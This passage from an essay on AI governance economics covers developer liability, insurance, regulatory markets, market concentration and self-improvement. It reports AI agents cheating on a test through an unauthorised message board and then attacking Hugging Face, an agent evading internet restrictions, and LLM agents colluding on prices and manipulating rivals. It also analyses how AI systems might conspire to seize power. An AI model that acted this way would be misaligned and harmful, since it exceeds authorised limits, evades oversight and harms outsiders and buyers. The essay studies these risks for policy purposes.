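An agent trained to pass its own tests may not care about a copy's score. But Pinter's model holds the agents' aims fixed, and the selection Hendrycks describes could change them. If buyers choose agents by their scores on visible tests, the agents that care most about such scores may sell best, and ψ will rise with each generation.

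## Do developers pay for the harm their systems cause?

If an agent ignores prices, its developer can still retrain it or take it off the market. Hanson expects developers to do this because, as he wrote in Quillette, they and their customers "mostly pay the price" of alignment mistakes.

Harm can cost a developer money through lost sales, court-awarded damages, or higher insurance premiums. A developer can have a reason to prevent harm even if it bears only part of it. Suppose a precaution costs $10 million a year and prevents $30 million of harm, $12 million to customers and $18 million to outsiders. If the developer would otherwise lose $6 million in profit from departing customers and pay outsiders $6 million in damages, the precaution saves the developer more than it costs. If the damages would be only $3 million, the precaution costs the developer $1 million more than it saves.

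The developer bears only 40 per cent of the harm. It will therefore skip any precaution that prevents less than $2.50 of harm per dollar spent, although society gains from any that prevents more than $1.

### What customers can punish

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reviews economic research on how firms respond to the accidents they cause. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in developers buying insurance, though it did not fund the research. In the simplest models, customers reduce what they will pay by the harm they expect. If a coding agent's faults are likely to cost each client $50 a month, clients pay $50 less for it, and a developer that can fix the faults for $30 per client gains by fixing them. If clients notice only $20 of the loss, they pay only $20 less, and fixing the faults costs the developer more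 than it gains.

Customers do notice hallucination, in which a language model presents invented claims as fact. Trout expects developers to work hard to reduce it, because unreliable models are of little use for important tasks and whoever solves the problem will win customers.

Competition can weaken the incentive to invest in safety when the research costs the same however many customers a developer has. Suppose a $10 million project would save each of an industry's 600,000 customers $50. If two developers split the customers equally, each could charge its customers $15 million more in total, so the project would be worthwhile for both. If five developers split them equally, each could charge only $6 million more, and none would fund it. Competition can also strengthen the incentive when customers see the products as close substitutes, because a developer with a slightly safer product can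 win many of its rivals' customers. Firms may then even spend more on safety than it is worth.

An accident at one developer may also drive customers away from all the others. Trout calls this an "AI Three Mile Island", after the 1979 accident at an American nuclear plant. Each developer considers its own lost sales but not its rivals', so developers may spend too little on preventing such an accident even if customers are easily frightened.

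### Damages and bankruptcy

Under current American law, the company whose server the coding agent broke into generally has to prove negligence to win damages, according to *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. That means showing that someone failed to take reasonable care. Its author, law professor Gabriel Weil, wants strict liability instead, under which the victim doesn't have to prove carelessness. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he points out that people who blast with dynamite or keep a tiger already have to pay for injuries even if they took reasonable precautions. He argues that the law should treat the development of advanced AI in much the same way.

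Strict liability would make it easier to win a case, but a firm can't pay more than it has. Lawyers call a firm judgment-proof if it can't pay the full damages it owes. Take a developer with $50 billion in assets and a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that costs $1 trillion. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the developer can expect to pay only $50 million a year, because it can pay at most $50 billion. It therefore has no financial reason to spend more than $50 million a year on removing the risk.

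Trout asks whether developers could pay a claim of $20 billion, roughly the most he thinks commercial insurers could cover for one company. Using figures from mid-2025, he concludes that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. Many smaller companies probably couldn't. OpenAI and Anthropic might have raised the money from investors, unless the claim scared them away, and both companies have grown considerably since. Trout therefore thinks bankruptcy is not the main reason large developers might take too little care, while Weil gives it more weight. Their disagreement depends partly on the size of the disaster, because a developer that could survive a $20 billion claim might still be unable to pay $1 trillion.

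Bankruptcy also costs the owners their future profits, which gives them a further reason to avoid it. But Trout discusses a model by the economists Evans and Gilpatric in which the effect of this motive depends on what threatens the firm. A firm whose survival depends mainly on avoiding accidents may take more care than society needs, while a firm more likely to fail through low profits takes less. A startup losing money in a race is more like the firm with low profits.

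Liability could in theory stop such a race. Tan calculates that if a disaster costs each of two developers D, private liability has to reach 2D to do so. With D at 100, as before, owing another 200 after a failure would raise the value at which a developer deploys from 10 to 60, the threshold a planner would choose. If the developer could pay only 50, its threshold would rise only to 22.5. Tan accepts that nobody could collect after an existential disaster, but argues that liability would still deter developers because they can't know in advance whether a failure would be survivable. That uncertainty preserves only part of the deterrent, since a developer that thinks ahead will count only the cases in which someone could make it pay.

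### Weil's damages for near misses

Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that courts charge developers for such disasters before they happen. Courts would award punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's own loss, when a misaligned system reveals its fault by doing limited harm but might have done far more.

Suppose the developer with $50 billion also has a 1 in 10 chance each year of a near miss, and a court adds $9.5 billion to the damages each time. The developer can then expect to pay another $950 million a year, which equals the part of the expected harm it would otherwise have avoided paying for by going bankrupt. It therefore has reason to spend up to $1 billion on a precaution that prevents both near misses and the disaster.

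The proposal works only if near misses are fairly common. In this example, they have to be at least 19 times as likely as the disaster, or the punitive damages would exceed the developer's assets too. Weil accepts that his scheme can deter only disasters associated with smaller, more likely incidents. An AI system that behaved well until it could escape human control would produce no near miss for which a court could punish its developer.

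Developers might also learn to prevent near misses without making disasters less likely. Halving the near misses in the example would save $475 million a year even if the chance of disaster stayed the same. Weil proposes that damages should depend heavily on how closely the two risks are connected. A court would have to judge, for instance, whether a filter that stops small break-ins also makes a large one less likely. It would also need an estimate of the chance of disaster. If expert estimates ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 a year, the right punitive damages would range from $950 million to $95 billion.

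American law greatly limits punitive damages, so the scheme would require a substantial legal change. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think liability should mostly fill gaps until governments regulate AI directly. Weil replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that liability directly addresses the core problem, which is that developers create risks for other people. By February 2026, his proposal combined liability with compulsory insurance that would increase with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to a Harvard College talk announcement (2026).

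### How a premium puts a price on risk

Insurance can restore some of the incentive that bankruptcy removes. Without insurance, a smaller developer with $5 billion in assets and a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $20 billion of damage can expect to pay $5 million a year. An insurer that covered the full amount would have to charge at least $20 million a year. A precaution that halved the risk would save the uninsured developer $2.5 million a year, but it would take $10 million off the insured developer's premium.

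This works only if the insurer can tell whether the developer has taken the precaution. If the premium is the same either way, the developer gains nothing from care and may become more careless, which economists call moral hazard. Insurers try to prevent this by making customers bear part of each loss, inspecting their work or refusing to insure them. Some also pay for research, and American car insurers jointly fund an institute that rates how well cars protect people in crashes. But Trout also cites cases in which insurers underpriced policies to win business, or helped customers avoid liability through box-ticking.

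The developer in the example would not buy the insurance voluntarily, because it would pay $20 million to avoid an expected loss of $5 million. A government would have to require it. Texas similarly required oil and gas producers to post bonds against environmental damage. Boomhower (2019) found in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* that about 6 per cent of producers promptly left the market. Most were small, and they were more likely to have poor environmental records than those that stayed. Groundwater contamination then fell, and other environmental outcomes improved.

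Premiums alone would do little to slow a race. In the earlier example, cutting safety work gained a developer $10 billion on average and added 2 percentage points to the risk of a trillion-dollar accident. An insurer that covered $20 billion of the loss would raise the premium by $400 million, which the developer would gladly pay to gain $10 billion. Trout has more hope for safety codes that developers would have to follow to get insurance. An insurer has no stake in which of its customers wins the race, so it has less reason to relax the code for any of them.

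### What insurers cover and exclude

At the end of 2025, few insurance policies mentioned AI explicitly. Policies for professional errors might pay if an AI agent gave a client false information or put a bug in the client's code, and general liability policies might pay if a product containing an agent injured someone. Some cyber policies might cover an agent that created a security weakness, though Trout considers this unusual. Brokers expected existing policies to cover most of the harm that AI had caused so far.

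As losses from AI increased, more insurers excluded them from their policies. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, prepared exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. Wider exclusions would leave developers and their clients to pay for more routine failures themselves. This would give them more incentive to prevent such failures, but it would also make some victims less likely to receive full compensation.

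Disasters were mostly uninsured even before these changes. Trout says policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure, which would probably include a payment network shared by banks. Policies also limit the payment for any single error, however many people it harms, which matters a great deal when thousands of clients rent copies of the same agent. If one fault in a coding agent leads 50 firms to claim $1 million each, a policy with a $5 million limit per error pays a tenth of the total.

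### Private regulators that compete for business

Insurers have a reason to write good safety rules because they pay for accidents. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose another kind of company that would write and enforce safety rules for a fee. Governments would decide what the rules must achieve, license private regulators that could achieve it, and require every developer to hire one. Developers could switch regulators, so the regulators would compete to offer cheaper and less disruptive methods. They wouldn't compete on the level of safety required, because governments would set it and could suspend or revoke their licences.

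Hadfield and Clark, who works at Anthropic, give the example of someone using an AI model to make a biological weapon. The government would license testing companies that could establish with high confidence that a model didn't increase this risk. A group of experts would decide what counts as high confidence and keep checking the companies' methods. Hadfield and Clark argue that the prospect of profit would attract money and skilled engineers to this work, which governments find hard to do. A government might also find it easier to supervise five or ten testing companies than a thousand AI companies.

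Developers who can choose their private regulator may hire the most lenient one. Hadfield and Clark discuss two precedents. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies had no formal government oversight, and the law protected them from liability for their mistakes. Before the two 737 MAX crashes, American aviation authorities relied heavily on Boeing to certify its own aircraft and underfunded their oversight of the company. Hadfield and Clark conclude that private regulators need close and well-funded supervision. They also warn that two or three developers may be too few to support several competing regulators.

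Governments can supervise regulators most easily where accidents are frequent. Within months, a government can compare the crash rates of self-driving cars under different regulators. But suppose a lenient regulator allows one AI disaster every 50 years on average and a strict one allows one every 500. After ten years, there is an 82 per cent chance that the lenient regulator has had no disasters, so the government may be unable to tell the two apart.

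### Evidence from other industries

Vehicle emissions testing already resembles a regulatory market. In New York, private garages test cars against a state standard, and drivers choose the garage. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues studied 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed cars at higher rates and were more likely to lose customers whose cars they failed. Lenient testing suited the drivers but exposed other people to more pollution.

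The evidence from nuclear power is more encouraging. After several American states opened their electricity markets to competition, utilities with regulated prices sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent companies. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) compared changes in safety at these reactors with changes at reactors that weren't sold. Safety did not get worse, and on some measures it improved. One plausible reason is that a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down, so the owner bears much of the cost of a minor fault. The same federal regulator also continued to inspect all the plants. The study measured faults and incidents that occurred, so it provides little evidence about the chance of a meltdown, in which most of the harm would fall on outsiders.

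Airline passengers have good reason to care about safety, but they can't inspect an aircraft's maintenance. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) examined 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that less profitable ones had more accidents, especially among the smaller carriers. The study compares airlines by profit rather than by number of rivals, so it points to a safety risk from competition only where competition reduces profits. It also suggests that buyers can't fully protect themselves from a risk they can't see.

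Trout cites one study that found industries with fewer competitors spent more on pollution control, and a later study that contradicts it. Competition therefore has no single effect on safety. But it made things worse among the garages, which are the closest parallel to a developer whose clients benefit from an agent that harms strangers.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a more direct test. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work independently on a difficult cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). About 1,200 of them found one another on an unauthorised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Greenblatt (2026), one of the outside investigators, writes that the agents used the board from 7 to 13 July to help one another cheat on the test.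 About 700 agents joined the attack, which grew out of this effort.

The investigators were two employees of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt, from the safety group Redwood Research. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). OpenAI published its own findings in August, on the same day as METR's report. Forlini noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything.

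Seven months earlier, Trout had imagined a similar case, in which a model escapes during testing and commits several major cybercrimes. He used it as an example of harm to outsiders, which customers do little to deter. No customer received a bad product because of the Hugging Face attack. Customers had a reason to leave only if they feared that OpenAI's agents would do something similar in their own systems. Some may have taken the attack as a sign of how capable the agents were.

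OpenAI did give up time and at least one product launch. In August, it announced a two-week pause in the training that prepares its latest models for release, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until the 28th. In September, it paused training of its most capable models after another agent got around internet restrictions, according to the Press Trust of India. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

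Delays cost a developer money, so these decisions are some evidence that harm to outsiders can affect what a developer does. But the fault in GPT-6.1 Astra would also have threatened buyers, who don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions. OpenAI may have been protecting its sales, worrying about regulation or trying to avoid another attack, and we can't tell from its decisions which motive mattered most.

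OpenAI's reported revenue kept rising. The Business Times put it above $40 billion a year in mid-August, and Axios, citing unnamed sources, put it near $70 billion at the end of September. The figures may not measure quite the same thing, and even if they are accurate, they don't show what OpenAI would have sold without the attack. If its revenue would otherwise have reached $75 billion, the attack cost it about $5 billion a year. A better test would compare customers whose contracts came up for renewal just before the news with those whose contracts came up just after.

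The effect on investors is equally hard to measure. OpenAI was still privately held, so it had no daily share price to fall when the news broke. Bloomberg reported in September that OpenAI was seeking funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March, but again nobody knows what the valuation would have been without the breach. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the breach that month. An inquiry may lead to stricter laws, but it doesn't make OpenAI pay for Hugging Face's repairs, and neither does a training pause or a cancelled launch.

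### When the government has to step in

If agents disabled the payment network that banks share, the government would probably have to rescue the banks, and perhaps the developer too if enough of the economy depended on it. A developer that expects a rescue has less reason to prevent the disaster.

Governments can ask for something in return for this protection. The United States promised to cover part of the cost of accidents at nuclear plants, but gradually replaced the promise with a scheme in which the industry shares the cost. Trout proposes a similar arrangement for AI. The largest developers would have to buy cover for the disasters that ordinary policies exclude, ideally from a single specialised insurer that they jointly own. The insurer could inspect all the developers and pay for safety research that none of them would fund alone. But a fund of $20 billion would cover only 2 per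 cent of a trillion-dollar loss, so most of the protection would have to come from the insurer's safety rules.

Hanson's premise is therefore most convincing when the harm falls on buyers and they can see it. Developers pay for third-party harm only as far as the law requires, and only up to what they can afford. They may never pay for institutional harm unless a government makes them pay in advance, through near-miss damages or compulsory insurance.

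## Would rival AI systems stay equal in power and independent?

If an AI system disabled the courts or took control of a government, people might have to rely on rival AI systems to resist it. These rivals would have to be strong enough to do so and unwilling to join it.

### How often the lead changes hands

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines more than 50 tests of AI models into one capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led this index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Seventeen other models then led in turn up to June 2026. Their median lead was about seven weeks, and the longest, by OpenAI's o1, was 98 days.

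These figures count models, so they overstate how often the lead passes from one company to another. On Epoch's scores, a series of OpenAI models led from December 2025 to June 2026, though the lead was small by the end. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June, scored 161.0 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3, and both scores are uncertain by several points.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are not far behind. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best of them had trailed the best closed models by four months on average, or 8 points on the index. The gap is wider in cybersecurity, which might decide a conflict between AI systems. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best open model in October 2026, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind. It could still turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received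 the update, for about $1,000 each.

No developer has kept a large lead for long since GPT-4. But the index measures individual models, and a developer with ten times as many processors can run ten times as many copies of an equally good model. Developers may also have stronger unreleased models.

### Why the market might become concentrated

GPT-4's early lead disappeared quickly, according to Korinek and Vipra's *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024). In September 2023, GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model, but by November 2024, 16 developers had models that surpassed the original version. In blind comparisons, users preferred OpenAI's best model to Google DeepMind's only about 55 per cent of the time. Elon Musk's xAI reached the top three within 17 months of its founding.

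However, Korinek and Vipra expect the costs of AI development to favour large companies. Training a model is very expensive, but serving one more customer is cheap. If training costs $10 billion and each customer costs $100 to serve, the average cost per customer is $200 for a developer with 100 million customers and $500 for one with 25 million. The larger developer can charge $300 and still make a profit, but the smaller one can't. One model can also write code, plan holidays and give health advice, so a developer can spread the training cost over many industries.

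These costs limit how many developers can survive. If customers pay the whole industry $60 billion a year more than it costs to serve them, and staying at the frontier costs each developer $10 billion a year, the market can support at most six developers. If that surplus doubles but the cost of staying at the frontier triples, the market can support at most four.

Korinek and Vipra report that spending on computing for leading models had grown about threefold a year, and that Google's Gemini Ultra cost about $130 million to train in 2023. At that rate, training a leading model would cost about $12 billion in 2027 and $350 billion in 2030. Spending can't outgrow the rest of the economy forever, but few companies could pay that much.

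Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that Nvidia had 98 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics processors in early 2024. A dominant supplier can help keep AI developers equal in power by selling to all of them on similar terms, but it could also put one ahead by supplying it first. Nvidia has invested in several AI companies, including OpenAI. Economic Policy's journal summary, *AI monopolies*, reports a concern that AI companies will have growing incentives to combine with suppliers of chips and data and with sellers of consumer products.

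A company's market share may be a poor measure of how powerful its AI is. At the end of 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft, which both sold OpenAI's models, had 69 per cent of the market for generative AI. They still led in users a year later, when several other models were nearly as good, possibly because customers are slow to leave a familiar product. A rival AI system can resist an attack without having many customers, but its developer needs enough income, or patient enough investors, to pay for the next round of training.

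### Can AI speed up its own development?

A lead of a few weeks might become decisive if AI systems start to make AI research much faster. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate how close this is. In their model, better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems help researchers find still better algorithms. Progress accelerates without any extra researchers or chips if

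return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of algorithms on capability > 1.

Each term is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at about 1, because research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year. They put the effect of algorithms on capability at about 6.5, using an exponential version of Epoch's index. The remaining term must therefore be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so a model that scores one point higher has to make AI research about 15 per cent more productive.

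The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When the older model came out in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which is about 9 per cent per point, compounded over the 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is probably too high, and faster engineering doesn't speed up every part of research.

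But 9 per cent is an average over a period in which the effect was probably growing. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last 10 of the 16 points, the gain would be about 15 per cent a point, roughly the threshold. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration very loose and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the company is giving AI systems a growing share of its development work, which is already speeding up that work. It also says that no AI system can yet design its own successor without people, and that such a system is not inevitable. Cunningham and colleagues report that the code each Anthropic engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. In a comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64 per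 cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for the 2025 models. Both figures come from Anthropic, and progress has not necessarily increased as much as the amount of code.

An acceleration might also be brief. Suppose training a model has two stages that each use half of the computing time, and AI researchers can improve only one of them. Cutting that stage's time by 90 per cent reduces the total by 45 per cent, but further improvements to it can never bring the reduction above 50 per cent. Research could also run short of data, or of chips for experiments. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that such friction will keep progress closer to a straight line, because adding more agents and computing power to a problem also adds waste and repetition.

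### Why a short lead could become a large one

If two developers' systems both double in capability every 12 months, and one developer is two months behind the other, the leader's system is always about 12 per cent more capable.

Now suppose that each doubling takes only three-quarters as long as the one before. The first takes 12 months, the second 9 and the seventh about 2. The second developer is still two months behind. When it completes its sixth doubling, the leader's system is nearly twice as capable as its own, and when it completes its ninth, about seven times as capable. One developer can end up with a far more powerful system even if both are equally good at research throughout. Friction would eventually stop the doublings from getting shorter, but perhaps not before the gap became dangerous.

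The leading developer's head start might also grow, because it can use a new model for its own research before selling it, while its rivals have to work with older ones. Cunningham and colleagues also describe a financial feedback loop, in which revenue from a better model pays for more chips, which help produce a still better model. Together with the economies of scale that Korinek and Vipra describe, these advantages could make it hard for a trailing developer to catch up.

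Other forces help rivals keep up. Researchers change jobs and publish their findings, and developers can train their models on a stronger model's answers (distillation). A shortage of chips can also keep rivals close, because the leader can't make full use of better algorithms until it has the hardware to run them. But if the leader already owns most of the chips, a shortage makes its position safer.

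Cunningham and colleagues think AI systems may first accelerate in narrow fields where software can easily check the results, such as programming and mathematics. Such a system might be poor at running a business or persuading a parliament but still far better than its rivals at finding flaws in software, and that advantage might be enough to disable them.

### What antitrust can do

Antitrust law can stop a leading developer from buying its rivals or cutting off their supplies. Officials in the United States, Britain and the European Union jointly warned in July 2024 about concentrated control of the resources AI developers need and about partnerships between large companies. Korinek and Vipra describe deals that might raise these concerns. Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI and paid the startup $650 million for a licence, which may have been a disguised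 takeover. In October 2024, OpenAI asked new investors not to fund its competitors.

Authorities can also make it easier for new companies to enter the market. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) says that the expected economic gains from AI depend largely on markets that are open to new companies and let users switch cheaply. Cheap switching also helps keep rival developers balanced in power, because a new developer that can win customers quickly has money for its next model.

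These measures do little about a developer that gets ahead through better research, because American law doesn't generally forbid a company from winning a monopoly by making a better product. Antitrust cases are also slow. The American government sued Google over its search business in October 2020, and it took until August 2024 for a judge to rule that the company had broken the law. At the recent rate, the lead in AI would change hands many times in four years. If progress accelerated, one developer might pull far ahead in that time.

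A government could go further and require the leader to sell rivals access to its newest model, so that they could all use it for research. That would keep the developers closer in power, but it would also spread any dangerous abilities the model had. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that developers may race faster when there are more of them in the market.

### How pricing algorithms learn to keep prices high

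Even equally powerful AI systems won't check one another if they cooperate. The best evidence on whether they would cooperate comes from algorithms that set prices.

Suppose two shops sell the same drink. At a high price, each earns $10 a day. If one undercuts the other, it earns $16 that day, but the other then cuts its price too, and both earn $6 a day from then on. If the shops value a dollar earned tomorrow at a fraction d of a dollar earned today, keeping the price high is worth 10/(1 − d), and undercutting is worth 16 + 6d/(1 − d). Keeping the price high is at least as good when d is 0.6 or more. The shops can therefore keep prices high without speaking, as long as they care enough about the future and expect retaliation.

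Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple learning programs would learn to collude on their own. Two programs repeatedly chose among 15 prices. With a unit cost of 1, the competitive price was about 1.47, and a monopolist would have charged about 1.92. The programs couldn't communicate, started with no information about the market, and could remember only the previous round's prices.

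The programs used Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of how much each price is worth after each pair of previous prices. After every round, a program updated the estimate for the price it had just charged:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit now + δ × best estimate for the next round).

Here α determines how quickly each program learns, and δ determines how much weight it gives to future rewards. At first the programs often chose prices at random, but over time they more often chose the price with the highest estimate.

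On average, the sellers' profits were 70 to 90 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. Adding more sellers weakened the collusion but didn't end it. In one typical setting, the figure fell from 85 per cent with two sellers to 64 per cent with three and 56 per cent with four.

To find out how the programs kept prices high, the researchers forced one of them to cut its price for a single round. The other cut its price in the next round, and then both gradually returned to their earlier prices. This punishment usually made the first cut unprofitable. The programs also charged less when the researchers set them to give less weight to future profits, as one would expect if the threat of punishment was keeping prices high.

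Some economists doubt that the programs learned to punish. Hadfield and Koh describe work by Abada and Lambin, who suggest that the programs don't explore enough. A program that got bad results from undercutting a few times early on may never try it again, even when it would be profitable. When researchers forced the programs to keep experimenting, prices moved towards the competitive level. Similarly, Dou, Goldstein and Ji found that trading algorithms can permanently abandon an aggressive strategy after losing money on it by chance.

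Buyers pay too much in either case, but the cause of the collusion affects whether better AI systems would reduce it. Collusion that depends on poor exploration should become rarer, because a more capable seller would probably notice that undercutting is profitable. Collusion that depends on credible punishment would not become rarer, because a more capable seller would understand the threat better.

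The programs also learned slowly, taking about 850,000 rounds on average in that setting, or more than 2,300 years for a shop that changed its prices once a day. But real sellers can train their software in simulations first. Hadfield and Koh mention evidence from German petrol stations, where pricing software spread from 2017. When two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted the software.

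### Language models as sellers

Language models need far less practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. Each agent could see up to 100 rounds of past prices and results and leave notes for itself. The researchers asked each agent to maximise its own firm's long-term profit and didn't mention collusion. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes this as apparently the first experimental study of autonomous collusion by such agents.

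The agents settled on prices above the competitive level, and many wrote in their notes that they wanted to avoid a price war. Small changes in the instructions affected prices, which were lower when the prompt included a reminder that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales.

Language models have also divided up markets. In a 2024 experiment described in *Institutional AI* (2026), agents with a memory of earlier rounds chose how much of several products to sell. Without communicating, they came to specialise in different products and so faced less competition. *Institutional AI* repeated the experiment with several combinations of models, including models from different developers, and found severe collusion in half of the 90 runs. A written rule against collusion made no reliable difference. When an automated overseer also punished signs of coordination, severe collusion fell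 to 5.6 per cent of runs. This supports the case for marketplaces with enforced rules, but only against a kind of misconduct that the overseer was designed to detect.

In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the company Andon Labs, AI agents run competing vending machines and can email one another. Each agent's instructions are to do whatever it takes to maximise its bank balance after a year. Andon Labs reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had persuaded its three competitors to fix prices at $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. The agents colluded openly, but Claude also took advantage of the others by directing them to expensive suppliers and, when one ran short of stock, selling it chocolate bars at a markup of up to 75 per cent.

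Collusion is harder to sustain when agents differ. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) finds this for agents that differ in patience, and notes that most experiments use nearly identical agents. In the drinks example, a shop with a d of 0.9 values high prices at $100 and undercutting at $70, so it keeps its price high. A shop with a d of 0.5 values the same options at $20 and $22, so it undercuts and the collusion ends. Real companies give their agents different instructions and data, so collusion may be less common in practice than in the laboratory.

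It may also take forms that these experiments don't measure. *Institutional AI* cites work in which an online marketplace and its sellers, without any agreement, separately learned strategies that harmed customers by exploiting the biases of their shopping agents.

These sellers colluded because charging buyers higher prices earned more money for the firms they worked for. The experiments therefore show that AI systems can find ways to cooperate at other people's expense, sometimes without communicating, but not that they would cooperate against their own developers. That would require the systems to have aims that conflict with their developers' and to expect the others to join them.

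### Could advanced AI systems cooperate without people?

Yudkowsky and Soares think that advanced AI systems could make agreements without people, by inspecting one another's minds or jointly building a successor. In *If Anyone Builds It*, they add that systems whose minds were too hard to read could redesign themselves to be easier to check, and that rivals might merge into one system to avoid the losses from competing.

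Hadfield and Koh discuss Tennenholtz's simple model of how inspection could produce cooperation. Each player in a game submits a program that can read the other player's program before it acts. Suppose two AI systems face Salib and Goldstein's prisoner's dilemma, with 3,000 each for peace, 1,000 each for war and 5,000 for a surprise attack. Each submits this program: "If the other program is identical to this one, keep the peace. Otherwise, attack."

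Both then keep the peace and get 3,000. If one submits a different program, the other attacks, and the one that changed its program can get at most 1,000. Neither gains by changing, so peace is an equilibrium even if the two will never meet again and no court can enforce it. People couldn't join such an agreement, because nobody can read a person's intentions in this way.

A joint successor could work even for AI systems with very different aims. In Salib and Goldstein's example of a war between equals, each side can expect 40 per cent of all resources. If two AI systems instead built a successor that used half of the resources for each system's aims, each would get 50 per cent. People would get a share only if they could threaten the plan or if one of the systems cared about them.

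The same reasoning weakens the hope that rival AI systems would restrain one another as rival states do. States arm themselves partly because they can't verify each other's promises. AI systems that could verify each other's promises might not need a balance of power. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know that this will happen, and they think it is hard to predict whether several comparable systems will exist at all. They argue that a plan is already in trouble if it depends on AI systems finding it hard to cooperate.

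### Why such a conspiracy might fail

Verification is much harder with real AI systems than with Tennenholtz's programs. Two models from different developers are never identical, so each would have to predict the other's behavior in situations new to both. This is difficult because, as Guive points out, neural networks are opaque. Each system would also have to check that the model it inspected was the one controlling the other's weapons or computing capacity. It could test a copy, but a well-hidden fault might appear only in circumstances the test didn't include.

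These obstacles may not last, because AI systems that are good enough at research to design their successors might also be able to make those successors easy to verify. The objection is therefore strongest for systems only slightly more capable than people, and less reassuring about much more capable ones.

AI systems may also have different goals. If one of them gives real weight to people's welfare, joining a plan to exclude people would work against its own goals. It might warn people, or insist that any successor the systems build together protect people too. But its influence would depend on its power. A system with a tenth of the resources might get little more than a tenth of what it asked for, and the others could leave it out if they didn't need its help.

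People could also reward AI systems for reporting a conspiracy. Since 1993, the US Department of Justice has similarly offered immunity from criminal charges to the first cartel member that confesses and meets the department's conditions. Each member then has to worry that another will confess first.

Suppose ten AI systems are considering a plan to seize power. Success would be worth 100 to each system and failure nothing. The plan has a 95 per cent chance of success if nobody reports it, so a system that was sure the other nine would stay silent would refuse any reward below 95 for reporting it. But if each of the others has an independent 5 per cent chance of reporting the plan, the chance that all nine stay silent is only about 63 per cent. The plan is then worth about 60, so a reward of 61 is enough to make reporting the better choice.

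AI systems have to believe they will receive the reward. An AI system won't report a plan if it expects its developer to delete it afterwards, or if it can't own what people promise to give it. The property and contract rights that Salib and Goldstein propose could help. People would also need to be able to investigate reports, because a reward gives AI systems a reason to invent conspiracies or falsely accuse a rival. If AI systems can inspect one another, conspirators can exclude likely informants before revealing the plan.

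### When copies are not rivals

The reward works in this example because the ten systems decide separately. If they are copies of one model and respond to the offer in the same way, either all report the plan or none does. A copy that decides to stay silent can then be nearly sure that the others will too, so the reward has to rise from 61 back to more than 95.

*If Anyone Builds It* treats any number of copies as one AI if they work towards the same end and don't seriously compete with one another, so a million copies may count as one AI or a million, depending on what they want. The two sellers in each of Fish's experiments ran on the same model but worked for different firms, so they had some reason to compete. OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face attack shared a task and helped one another, so they would count as one AI, as would Pinter's common controller, which decides for every firm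 at once.

Counting the agents in a market is therefore a poor way to estimate how many independent systems could restrain one another. Even counting developers can give too high an estimate, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

Some of the forces that keep rivals equal also make them more alike. A developer that trains its model on a stronger model's answers may catch up faster, but its model may pick up the stronger model's faults. Companies that start from the same open-weight model can compete without paying for their own training, but their models begin with the same weaknesses. A developer that builds its model in its own way would provide a more independent check, but may find it harder to keep up.
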